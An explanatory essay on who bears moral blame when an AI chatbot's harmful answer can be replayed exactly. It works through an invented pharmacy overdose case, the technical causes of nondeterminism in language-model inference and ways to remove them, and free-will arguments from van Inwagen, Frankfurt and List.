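# Moral responsibility for AI outputs that can be exactly reproduced

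## What does it mean to replay an AI's output, and why would it bear on blame?

Exact replay means running an AI model again with everything that affects its output held fixed, so that the second output matches the first word for word. Engineers use it to test software and investigate incidents. It also bears on an old problem in philosophy and law, because an output that anyone with the right records can reproduce looks like something that had to happen, and people are reluctant to blame anyone for what had to happen. When such an output does harm, blame could fall on the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it into service, the user who typed the question or, on some views, the system itself.

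### The pharmacy case

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website. The chain did not build the chatbot's language model but pays another company to use it. A parent asks how much of a liquid painkiller to give a feverish child. The chatbot answers with ten times the safe dose, the parent gives it, and the child goes to hospital with liver damage. The chain's log holds everything that went into the answer, including the seed, the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and so fixes every "random" draw that follows. Investigators run the model again from the log a hundred times and get the same words every time.

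Next they rerun the same model on the same input 10,000 times, with a fresh seed each time, to see what else the chatbot might have said. In the rare version of the case, 2 of these reruns give the harmful dose, and in the systematic version 9,300 do. The failure rate, meaning the share of fresh-seed reruns that give the harmful output, is 0.02% in the rare version and 93% in the systematic one, although the exact replays look the same in both. The case and its numbers are invented.

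The elements of this invented case are realistic. In September 2026 Loblaw, the Canadian owner of the Shoppers Drug Mart pharmacies, launched a health chatbot that also gives information about medicines. It handled more than 100,000 questions in its first week, The Canadian Press reported in *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). If that many parents sent the invented chain's chatbot the identical question, the rare version would produce about twenty overdoses and the systematic version about 93,000. Tenfold errors are a familiar hazard in children's medicine, where a misplaced decimal point can cause one, according to *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* (2012). Repeated paracetamol doses above 75 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day seem to poison children under six, according to *Paracetamol as a toxic substance for children* (2015),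 and a single tenfold dose exceeds that amount.

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes, including a dangerously high dose, in the medication advice given by OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026). *User Beware*, a 2026 case series on dosing for patients with kidney impairment, is the closest real counterpart to fresh-seed reruns. Users gave the same chatbot the same prompt three times, and the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% with OpenEvidence and 469% with ChatGPT. Three runs are far too few to detect a failure rate of 2 in 10,000, and more than the seed changes between runs of a commercial chatbot. Still, anyone who saw only one of those answers would have had a poor idea of the others.

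### How the answer comes about

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by the developer's training process. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe generation as a loop. The model computes the probabilities, software called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the loop repeats with the longer text. Because each token becomes part of the text used to compute the next probabilities, one early pick can change everything after it.

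The decoder may always take the most probable token. Often it samples instead, which Hydari and Iqbal explain as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. Each token gets a stretch of the line as long as its probability, the pseudorandom generator supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the decoder takes the token whose stretch contains that number. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's answer has got as far as the number of millilitres, and only "5" and "50" have any chance. In the rare version "5" covers the line from 0 to 0.9998, and "50" has the sliver above it. A draw of 0.99991 gives "50". In the systematic version "5" stops at 0.07, and the same draw of 0.99991 gives "50" again. (In a real answer the dose would depend on many draws, but the principle is the same.)

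The draw only looks random. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that turns a seed into a long, patternless-looking series of numbers, and the same seed always yields the same series. The whole answer is therefore the value of a function with five inputs:

> output = F(weights, full context, decoding settings, seed, numerical execution)

The full context is all the text the model receives: the parent's question, the chain's hidden instructions, any earlier conversation and any documents the software has fetched. The decoding settings include the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Numerical execution is how the hardware carries out and rounds the arithmetic. If all five are fixed, only one output is possible. Fixing them all is hard, since even other requests on the same server can affect the rounding.

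Hydari and Iqbal conclude that an output can be stochastic and still repeatable. Until someone fixes the seed, the accurate description of the chatbot's answer is a set of possible texts, each with a probability; after that, it is one text. Both descriptions are true of the same machine, and much of the disagreement about blame comes from people having different descriptions in mind.

Different parties also control different inputs among the five. The developer settled the weights. The chain wrote the hidden instructions and, in many arrangements, chose the decoding settings, while the parent supplied the question. The seed usually comes from the software, and nobody picks it with a purpose. This makes blame harder to assign in the rare version, where almost any other seed would have spared the child. The decoding settings are more likely to reflect a decision that someone could defend or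 regret. Lowering the temperature looks cautious but helps only if the model already favours the right dose. In the two-token example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would cut the rare failure to about one in 25 million but raise the systematic failure from 93% to more than 99%.

### What it takes to deserve blame

The seed helped to cause the overdose, but nobody would blame a number for it. A person can also cause a harm without being blameworthy, that is, without deserving moral blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Causing the explosion does not by itself make them blameworthy.

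Philosophers usually hold that a person is blameworthy only if they acted with enough freedom (the control condition) and were suitably aware of what they were doing (the knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. On the usual view, he loses that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he ignored a conspicuous sign above the button.

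To be directly blameworthy, John would plausibly have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might result, and at least one alternative. Some philosophers think he must have believed that Mary might break an arm, others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt, and many ask what he could reasonably have foreseen instead of what he actually foresaw.

This matters in the pharmacy case. Nobody at either company believed that this particular parent would get this particular answer, but many people there presumably believed that the chatbot would sometimes get a dose wrong. Everyone has an excuse if blame requires the specific belief, but if the general belief is enough, much of the staff may meet the knowledge condition, including people who had no say over the launch.

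Control is no easier to assign, because many people each had a little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) calls this the problem of many hands and illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors played a part, as did inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports. Any one of these failings might not have killed anyone without the others. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

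Someone can be answerable for a decision without being blameworthy for it. A person is answerable when others may properly ask for the reasons behind the decision, though philosophers use the word in more than one way. The pharmacist who approved the chatbot is answerable for approving it. If she tested it thoroughly and had every reason to trust the results, she has a good answer and does not deserve blame.

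Liability is different again, because it means owing a legal remedy, usually money, to the person one has injured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case on careless injury, in which a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but increased it, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because the standard was the care of a reasonable person, and his fell short. A person can also deserve blame without being liable. An engineer who knew about the systematic fault and kept quiet would deserve blame even if, by luck, no parent ever asked the question and nobody had an injury to sue over.

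### Where determinism comes in

A process is deterministic if its complete starting state allows only one outcome. Generating the chatbot's answer from all five inputs is deterministic in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism describes determinism about the world as a much stronger thesis, that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future, human actions included.

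Incompatibilism is the view that nobody could be free and responsible in a deterministic world. Its supporters reason that people cannot control the distant past or the laws of nature, and so cannot control whatever follows from them. Compatibilists hold that an agent can be free and responsible even if its acts are determined. They point out that the agent may still have chosen a determined act for its own reasons, without being coerced. In 1930, Moritz Schlick defined freedom as the opposite of compulsion.

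The dispute stays abstract for humans because nobody can return a driver to the same brain state on the same street and watch what happens. With a chatbot, the equivalent experiment takes minutes. It establishes much less than determinism about the whole world, since it tests one computation and not physics or brains. But it removes the usual uncertainty about whether exactly the same conditions could have produced a different output, which is why a technical feature of software is relevant to an argument about free will.

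### Two opposite reactions

One reaction to the hundred identical replays is that a machine that could only say this cannot be to blame, so its makers must be. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion: language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility, which stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. His reasoning differs because he does not think free will requires indeterminism. In his view, the model fails to qualify because it does not recognise reasons as reasons or take its outputs as its own commitments, and picking a token at random gives it neither capacity. If he is right, the chatbot would be just as blameless if its draws were truly random, so the replay does not help show that it is blameless.

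Anyone who argues that an exact replay excuses the AI has to say that being determined is itself an excuse. The drawback is that if human brains turn out to be deterministic too, the same excuse covers the engineers. Tigard (2021), however, uses existing accounts of responsibility in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* to argue that people might, in some sense, hold AI systems responsible.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) supports the second half of the reaction, that the makers must be to blame. It compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. The maker of a one-sided die knows what it will show, while the maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the roll. Similarly, a developer's choices of data and training shape the whole distribution of outputs without selecting a particular one. On this account, randomness excuses nobody, because culpability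 moves from the particular output to the choice of distribution. Each party is culpable in proportion to what it knew or should have known about the risk of rare but harmful outputs.

The systematic version fits this well, since a die that lands on an overdose 93% of the time is badly made. In the rare version, Hilbert's test is whether a reasonable alternative design or a proper warning was available, and the answer could be no. So "must" is too strong. It's possible that neither the machine nor any human is blameworthy. The result may be a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. Replay can hide such a gap by making the model look like a die that can land only one way. It looks that way only because the investigators have the seed, which the developer didn't have when it built the model.

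The opposite reaction is that replay changes nothing, since it only repeats what happened. A recording of a car crash shows the same crash every time, and no one thinks better or worse of the driver for that. Nothing the investigators do afterwards can alter what the companies knew and did before the parent typed the question. The two versions of the case support this view. Their replays are identical, yet a company that released a chatbot that fails 93% of the time on a common question seems to have behaved far worse than one whose chatbot fails twice in ten thousand times.

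Unlike a recording, a replay can be altered to test what caused the output. Someone with the chain's log can remove a line of the hidden instructions, leave the rest alone and run the model again, whereas a film of a crash can't show what would have happened with better brakes. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using seeded runs in much this way to isolate causes when engineers test a system before release. The chain could have run such tests before the launch as well as after the injury.

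Both reactions leave important questions open. Can a company hold all five inputs fixed? If it can, did the chatbot lack a choice in any sense that counts, or should we look at whether it responds to reasons? Does it matter that other people designed it to respond as it does? Was the overdose foreseeable just because someone could, in principle, have computed it in advance? What can investigators learn about fault by running the model again? Courts face practical versions of these questions because they have to decide whose knowledge counts when a machine makes a contract, and who pays when its output injures a child.

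## When can an AI's output be reproduced exactly?

An exact replay needs the same five inputs as the original run. Storing a seed is easy, but repeating the arithmetic bit for bit is harder because the rounding in the calculations for one customer's answer can depend on how many others were using the server at the time.

### From scores to a chosen token

The model's calculation ends with one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-support system has four possible next steps. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. A function called softmax turns such scores into probabilities that add up to one:

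> probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

When the temperature T is 1, the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A pseudorandom draw below 0.637 selects looking up the order, and one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects escalating the case, so a draw of 0.70 selects escalation.

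The random number generator used to draw each token has an internal state, which the seed sets at the start and each draw changes. If two copies of a model have the same text and the same generator state, they compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and add the same token. Their texts and generator states then still match, so every later token matches too. Hydari and Iqbal's argument requires that both copies use the same number of draws in the same order, and that the same text always produces exactly the same scores. On a busy server, the scores for the same text often differ slightly.

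This is also why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text. The formula would divide by zero, so the software usually takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. The seed no longer matters because nothing is drawn at random, but a small change in the scores can still give a different token the highest score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference is enough to reverse their order, and the model then continues with a different recipe.

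With sampling and a fixed seed, rounding can change the output if a draw lands close to the boundary between two tokens. In the rare version of the pharmacy case, the draw was 0.99991 and the boundary between "5" and "50" was at 0.9998. The same draw would give the safe dose only if the gap between the two tokens' scores widened by about 0.8, and rounding seldom changes scores that much. But a long answer takes hundreds of draws, and any of them could land near a boundary.

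### Why the same sum can give different results

Computers store these scores, and the numbers used to calculate them, with a limited number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. It adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. It adds another 4 and gets 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real machines keep more digits, but a model adds up far more numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example with eight numbers whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 slightly different totals.

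Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split a long sum among many small processors and then combine the partial totals. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which can change the results. Varying batch sizes are the largest source of the problem, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Many engineers had assumed that the results varied because the partial totals were combined in whatever order the processors finished, but when Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched to the last bit. If exactly the same requests arrived together again, the server would produce exactly the same answers. Users can't control who else is online, so to them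 the output seems to vary at random.

The other requests affect the output through their number and length, not their content. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) changed the text of the neighbouring requests and never saw an effect on the first one. The text of another customer's question about cough syrup could not influence the parent's answer in this way, though the question's presence in the batch might change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

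Thinking Machines Lab also measured the effect on whole answers by giving a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the model gives the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the routines that add up the numbers with ones that use the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a much smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

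Near-ties are common enough to make this a practical problem. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million token positions and found that it was below 0.1 at about 1% of them. Moving to another type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063, so at least one token in a long answer is likely to change. More precise arithmetic that cuts rounding error tenfold also cuts these changes roughly tenfold, but no level of precision eliminates them.

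Many of these flips change only the wording, but some change whether an answer is correct or how a model calls other software. Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found the problem worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. Changing only the batch size and the type and number of GPUs moved accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 9% and the length of an answer by up to 9,000 tokens. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, tested 188 requests that required a model to call a piece of software, and changing the batch altered the call in two of them.

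Batch effects, like the seed, bring luck into the question of blame. Nobody at the pharmacy chain or the model's developer decides how many people will be online when a parent asks about a dose. Unlike the seed, though, the batch size is something few companies would think to record.

### Ways to make the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's routines, known as batch-invariant kernels, are now an option in SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for running language models. They slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a 24–36% loss of throughput in SGLang. In one test, 11 requests ran together at 931 tokens per second, but the whole batch dropped to 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

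Gond and colleagues' method adds computation only for requests that must be repeatable. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes a block of them in a fixed order. If the two versions match, the user receives the text. Otherwise, the server discards everything after the last matching token, adds the correct next token and continues. With this method, the same mixed batch ran at 911 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be repeatable, the server recomputed at most 11% of its tokens. The researchers tested the method on one fairly small model.

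BlockLock avoids the checking by keeping the shape of the calculation constant. It pads each protected request to a standard length and fixes the number of requests in the batch, so the software always splits the sums in the same way. BlockLock gave the same text in all paired runs, compared with 52.59% for ordinary batching. It took 5.4–6.9% longer than standard vLLM on average, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time. On one workload, the padding added 43.5%. Qi and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, and their guarantee does not hold if the batch size or GPU type changes.

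That last limit matters for investigations, which may happen years later on newer machines. Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders even for the same batch. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on four sets of test questions using three types of GPU. With ordinary software, between 31% and 100% of the questions in a set produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. Their method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of the sums in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. It brought the figure to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, one question still produced different text but the same final answer. ReproFuse runs at 1.17 to 3.1 times the speed of LayerCast, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues, but LayerCast is much slower than ordinary inference.

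All of these methods change how the server works while it is answering. Someone who only wants to be able to replay an answer later may not need any of them. Cankaya used standard, unmodified software and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever the conditions were the same. Besides the sampling details, the operator has to record:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format the server used
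- how the work was divided among GPUs
- the version of every relevant piece of software
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change, and the last is one whole number per step. Reproducing an output on some servers also requires the lengths of the neighbouring requests. Different physical cards of the same GPU model gave identical results, even at different hosting companies. But one upgrade of NVIDIA's GPU software changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, so a company that wants to replay old answers has to keep old versions of the software.

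Cankaya found one exception. In some routines for models with heavily compressed weights, the result depends on the order in which processors finish, so it varies from run to run even under identical conditions. Qi and colleagues found another on NVIDIA's H100, where a default routine gave different texts for the same request even when nothing else was in the batch. At the 280th token, one candidate's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, and it no longer ranked first. Neither problem is hard to avoid once an operator knows about it, but an operator that has never tested its own set-up can't be sure that its logs are enough to reproduce an output exactly.

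Reproducing an output may not require the original type of GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary processors. In the most complicated part of the calculation, it matched all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens. So far the program handles only models that use all their weights for every token, while most leading models use only some of them. Cankaya expects the approach to extend to those models.

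### Replaying an agent

Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces its chatbot with an agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent can look up a child's prescriptions, search medicine leaflets and place an order. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation in such systems into layers, and each layer needs its own records.

| Layer | In the pharmacy agent | What a replay needs |
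|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The draw that picks "50" over "5" | The seed and decoding settings |
| Model computation and serving | Rounding that depends on the batch | The GPU model, software versions and batch sizes |
| State and context | Leaflet passages and earlier chats that the software adds to the question | The exact text that reached the model |
| Parsing and orchestration | A rule that retries a faulty order or calls in a pharmacist | The same code, and the timing of any timeouts |
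| Tools and environment | The stock database, a web page, the clock | Recorded results in place of live ones |
| Consequences | The parent receives the medicine and gives it | Nothing can replay this layer; investigators have to trace it |

Overlooking a small detail in one layer can cause differences that seem to come from another. The standard prompt format of one model that Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date without the user seeing it. When their tests ran past midnight, the changed date caused up to 37.6% of the answers to diverge. This looked just like a difference between GPUs until they held the date constant.

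Commercial agents have many features that change the text the model works from. In October 2026 OpenAI began letting developers swap an agent's tools in the middle of a session. Its service also condenses long conversations in the background by default, and it can give the model periodic reminders of the time. The same month OpenAI made it possible to retrieve the messages and tool calls from a single turn, which are part of what a replay requires. Hydari and Iqbal would also log the assembled context, failed checks, retries and every change to the agent's stored state.

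Replaying an agent from recorded results also avoids ordering the medicine twice. Rerunning it with a new seed is harder, because the agent may search for a different leaflet or query a different record, and the log won't contain the results. Investigators then need a working copy of the databases as they stood on the day of the original run. Without one, they can show what the agent did but can't estimate its failure rate.

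### Who can run the replay

The invented pharmacy chain has an unusually complete log, which contains everything that went into the answer. In practice, a business that rents a model has the parent's question and its own hidden instructions, but the provider has the weights and the servers, and only the provider could know the batch sizes. The parent may have only a screenshot. An exact replay then depends on the cooperation of a company that might be to blame.

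Providers promise customers little reproducibility. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) offered "(mostly) consistent outputs". Customers also received a "fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI alters its systems. They can use it to tell when an old answer may no longer be repeatable, but not to restore the old system. OpenAI has since archived the guide, and *Create chat completion*, its reference page for the older interface, points new projects to one called Responses. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that OpenAI was phasing the seed out of the older interface and that Responses had none.

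Microsoft still describes a seed setting for the OpenAI models it hosts, but promises only a "best effort" and adds that allowing longer answers generally makes them less repeatable. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Watermarks may make exact reproduction harder still. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026, text from several Claude models carries a hidden statistical mark, which may be missing from one model's text if the customer changes the temperature. This suggests that the mark depends on how the decoder picks tokens. If so, a replay would have to reproduce the marking too.

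Providers also withdraw old models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) points out that anyone who relies on a remote model depends on a vendor who can change it or end the service. Once either happens, the chain's log cannot be used for a replay unless the provider kept the weights, by choice or because the law required it, and agrees to run them again. Hatta lists what shaped the weights, including the training data, the random numbers, the software and the hardware. Even a developer that disclosed all of this could not be sure of rebuilding lost weights bit for bit by repeating the training.

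A business that downloads a model with openly available weights and runs it on its own machines is in a much better position to reproduce an output. It can archive the weights and software, log its batch sizes and give everything to an outside expert. So the ability to replay an output depends partly on which supplier the deployer picks, a choice it makes before anything goes wrong.

### The case against determinism

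Joshi and colleagues think engineers should not aim for identical outputs. In their view, tying a language model to a single answer per question hides what people most need to know about it. They report that models that looked reliable on a standard prompt often failed when testers reworded it, and that some dangerous answers appeared only when testers took many samples. They also warn that once an attacker finds a prompt that breaks a deterministic system, that prompt will work every time.

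In the pharmacy case, if the chain tests the rare version at a sampling temperature of zero, the chatbot gives the right dose every time and the testers find nothing. If the chain then launches it at temperature 1, one parent in 5,000 gets the overdose.

However, this objection is to testing or running a system with greedy decoding alone, which exact replay doesn't require. Gond and colleagues describe a sampling routine in SGLang that derives all its randomness from the seed. A company can give every request a new seed, keep the full variety of answers and still repeat any one of them later.

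Joshi and colleagues prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, where individual answers may differ but their frequencies stay the same from one set of runs to the next. Estimating a failure rate requires only this weaker kind of stability. In the two-token example, suppose that switching to another type of GPU shifts the gap between the scores by 0.063, the median that Cooper and colleagues measured. If the shift favours the overdose, the failure rate rises from 2 to about 2.1 in 10,000 in the rare version, and from 93% to 93.4% in the systematic one. Investigators who have lost the seed and the original hardware may never reproduce the exact answer the parent received, but with the weights and the full context, they could still find out whether the chain's chatbot gave the overdose rarely or systematically.

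## Does a fixed output mean the system had no choice?

The pharmacy chatbot gives the tenfold dose every time all five inputs are held fixed. A well-known argument about free will supports the conclusion that it had no choice. Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, developed the argument for human beings in a deterministic world. It is easier to apply to a chatbot because engineers can write down the chatbot's complete starting state.

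### The consequence argument

Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes a short 1983 statement of the argument, which rests on the incompatibilist point that nobody controls the remote past or the laws of nature.

In *The Powers of Rational Beings*, van Inwagen (2009) calls a fact "untouchable" if no human being could ever have done anything about it, however knowledgeable or lucky they were. The fact that there were once dinosaurs is untouchable, but the fact that a safe stays locked is not, since someone might guess the combination. He then adds a rule he calls the Principle: if p is untouchable, and it is also untouchable that if p then q, then q is untouchable too.

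*How to Make Beta Better*, a 2025 article on this rule, gives the formal version. N p means that p is true and nobody has ever had a choice about it, and □ means "necessarily". p₀ stands for the state of the world in the remote past, l for the laws of nature, and p for any truth.

1. □((p₀ and l) → p), which is what determinism says.
2. □(p₀ → (l → p)), which rearranges line 1.
3. N(p₀ → (l → p)), because nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
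4. N p₀, because nobody has a choice about the past.
5. N(l → p), from lines 3 and 4 by the Principle.
6. N l, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N p, from lines 5 and 6 by the Principle.

For the chatbot, let p₀ be the five inputs at the moment it starts to answer, l the rules of arithmetic and the physics of the hardware, and p the fact that the answer gives ten times the safe dose. N now means that the chatbot had no choice. Line 4 seems true, since the chatbot chose none of the five inputs. The chatbot's own words are added to the context as it answers, but they also follow from the starting state, so the same reasoning applies to them. Line 6 is even harder to doubt, because no chatbot can change the result of a multiplication.

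The chatbot differs most from a person on line 1, because the hundred exact replays directly support that line. The conclusion is also narrower, because it covers only the chatbot. The overdose was beyond the chatbot's control, but unless determinism holds for people too, a pharmacist could have rewritten the hidden instructions and an engineer could have blocked questions about doses.

Anyone who wants to resist the argument has to find fault with the Principle, and an early version of it failed. Uzquiano's *The Consequence Argument* illustrates the problem using a coin that someone could have tossed yesterday but didn't. They had no choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. The early rule then implies that they had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But they did, since they could have tossed it. Van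 Inwagen revised his definition, and the 2009 version handles this case by mentioning luck. With luck, a toss would have come up heads, so the coin's not landing heads was never untouchable.

Unlike the coin toss, the seed is no exception, even though a luckier seed would have given the parent the safe dose. Luck helps only someone who is in a position to try something, like the person holding the coin. The seed is set before the chatbot's computation begins, so the chatbot is never in a position to try for a luckier one.

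Van Inwagen finds the Principle almost impossible to doubt, but he admits that such certainty can mislead. According to special relativity, a fly moving forward at 30 kilometres an hour inside an aeroplane travelling at 800 has a ground speed very slightly below 830, even though exactly 830 seems beyond question. Compatibilists have to say either that the Principle is another claim that seems obvious but is false, or that responsibility does not require a choice in this sense.

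### Responsibility without alternatives

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In its best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones will decide against the action, he will intervene with a threat, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do exactly what Black wants, so Black does not intervene.

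Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt's explanation is that Jones's lack of alternatives had no influence on what he did. If Black had not been there, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.

A chatbot like this isn't hard to build. Suppose the chain's software contains a faulty filter that changes any dose below 50 millilitres to 50. The model produces "50" by itself, so the filter has nothing to change. The filter guaranteed the overdose but did not cause it, so the model's error must have another cause.

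The weights and the seed are different, because they did produce the answer. Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty when he considered a revised principle, on which people are not responsible if they acted *because* they could not have done otherwise. He saw that this might excuse every determined act, so he proposed instead that people are not responsible if they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Someone who was bound to do something may also have really wanted to do it, and Frankfurt thinks such a person may well be responsible.

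If he is right, we can't tell from a hundred identical replays whether the chatbot is responsible. We would also have to know whether the overdose came from anything that deserves to be called the chatbot's own reasons, which is close to Fischer and Ravizza's condition of guidance control. A chatbot without reasons of its own would be blameless, though not because it lacked alternatives.

*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one. It argues that people who start out believing that responsibility requires an alternative have no good reason to change their minds when they hear about Black and Jones. Some incompatibilists accept Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility does not require an alternative, but remain incompatibilists. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, describes the view of Eleonore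 Stump and Linda Zagzebski that determinism rules out responsibility because a determined agent is not the ultimate source of what it does. This objection fits a chatbot very well, since other people made it what it is, and it leads towards arguments about manipulation and design.

### Alternatives at the level of the agent

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, thinks Frankfurt gives up too much. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the requirement that a free agent could have done otherwise and argues that a deterministic machine might meet it. He sets three conditions for free will:

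- **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests for all three by asking what best explains the system's behavior. Political scientists explain votes by assuming that voters have several parties to choose from, compare them and pick one. If the best explanation of an AI system also assumes that it compares options and picks one, List takes that as evidence that the system really is an agent with options. He doesn't think it matters whether the agent is predictable. His friends can predict that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant, because they know he dislikes it, but he still chooses his drink.

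List answers determinism by distinguishing two levels of description. At the lower level, a computer performs simple operations on ones and zeros, and its exact state allows only one next step. At the higher level, it has something like beliefs and goals. Many different lower-level states can realise the same higher-level state, and they may lead to different actions. So the exact state can have only one possible future even though the higher-level state has several. List holds that free will depends on what is possible given the higher-level state.

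In *Mechanical Choices* (2022), List wants an agent's alternatives to be real possibilities for the agent as it actually was. He rejects as too weak the older compatibilist reading, on which "she could have done otherwise" means "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to."

List would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. Without this limit, almost any machine would qualify. We can describe a chess computer as an agent that considers the legal moves and chooses the best, but a fixed rule that takes it from each position to the next explains its behaviour just as well. The same is true of a thermostat, which we could describe as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warmer. List thinks an AI system could meet the condition if it were so complex that nobody could explain it in any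 other way.

Even then, the system need not be morally responsible. List thinks responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought. In his view, great apes plausibly have free will, but animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A chatbot might therefore pass all three of his tests for free will and still not be the kind of thing that can be blamed for an overdose.

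### A real alternative, or ignorance of the seed?

The pharmacy chatbot lets us test List's reply on a case where the lower level is known. Only one answer is possible if all five inputs are fixed. If the seed is left out, both "5" and "50" are possible, with probabilities of 99.98% and 0.02% in the rare version. The seed carries no information about children, fever or medicine, so it seems reasonable to leave it out of a description of what the chatbot "believes" and "wants", and under that description the chatbot has two possible futures.

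An incompatibilist can answer with an image from van Inwagen's 2009 chapter, where he pictures determinism as a drawing of a road with several branches that come very close to the main line without touching it. The road appears to fork when seen from across the room, but up close there is only one way to go. For an incompatibilist, leaving out the seed similarly makes it look as if the chatbot had alternatives. The investigators can check the log, and they find that no path led from the chatbot's actual starting state to "5".

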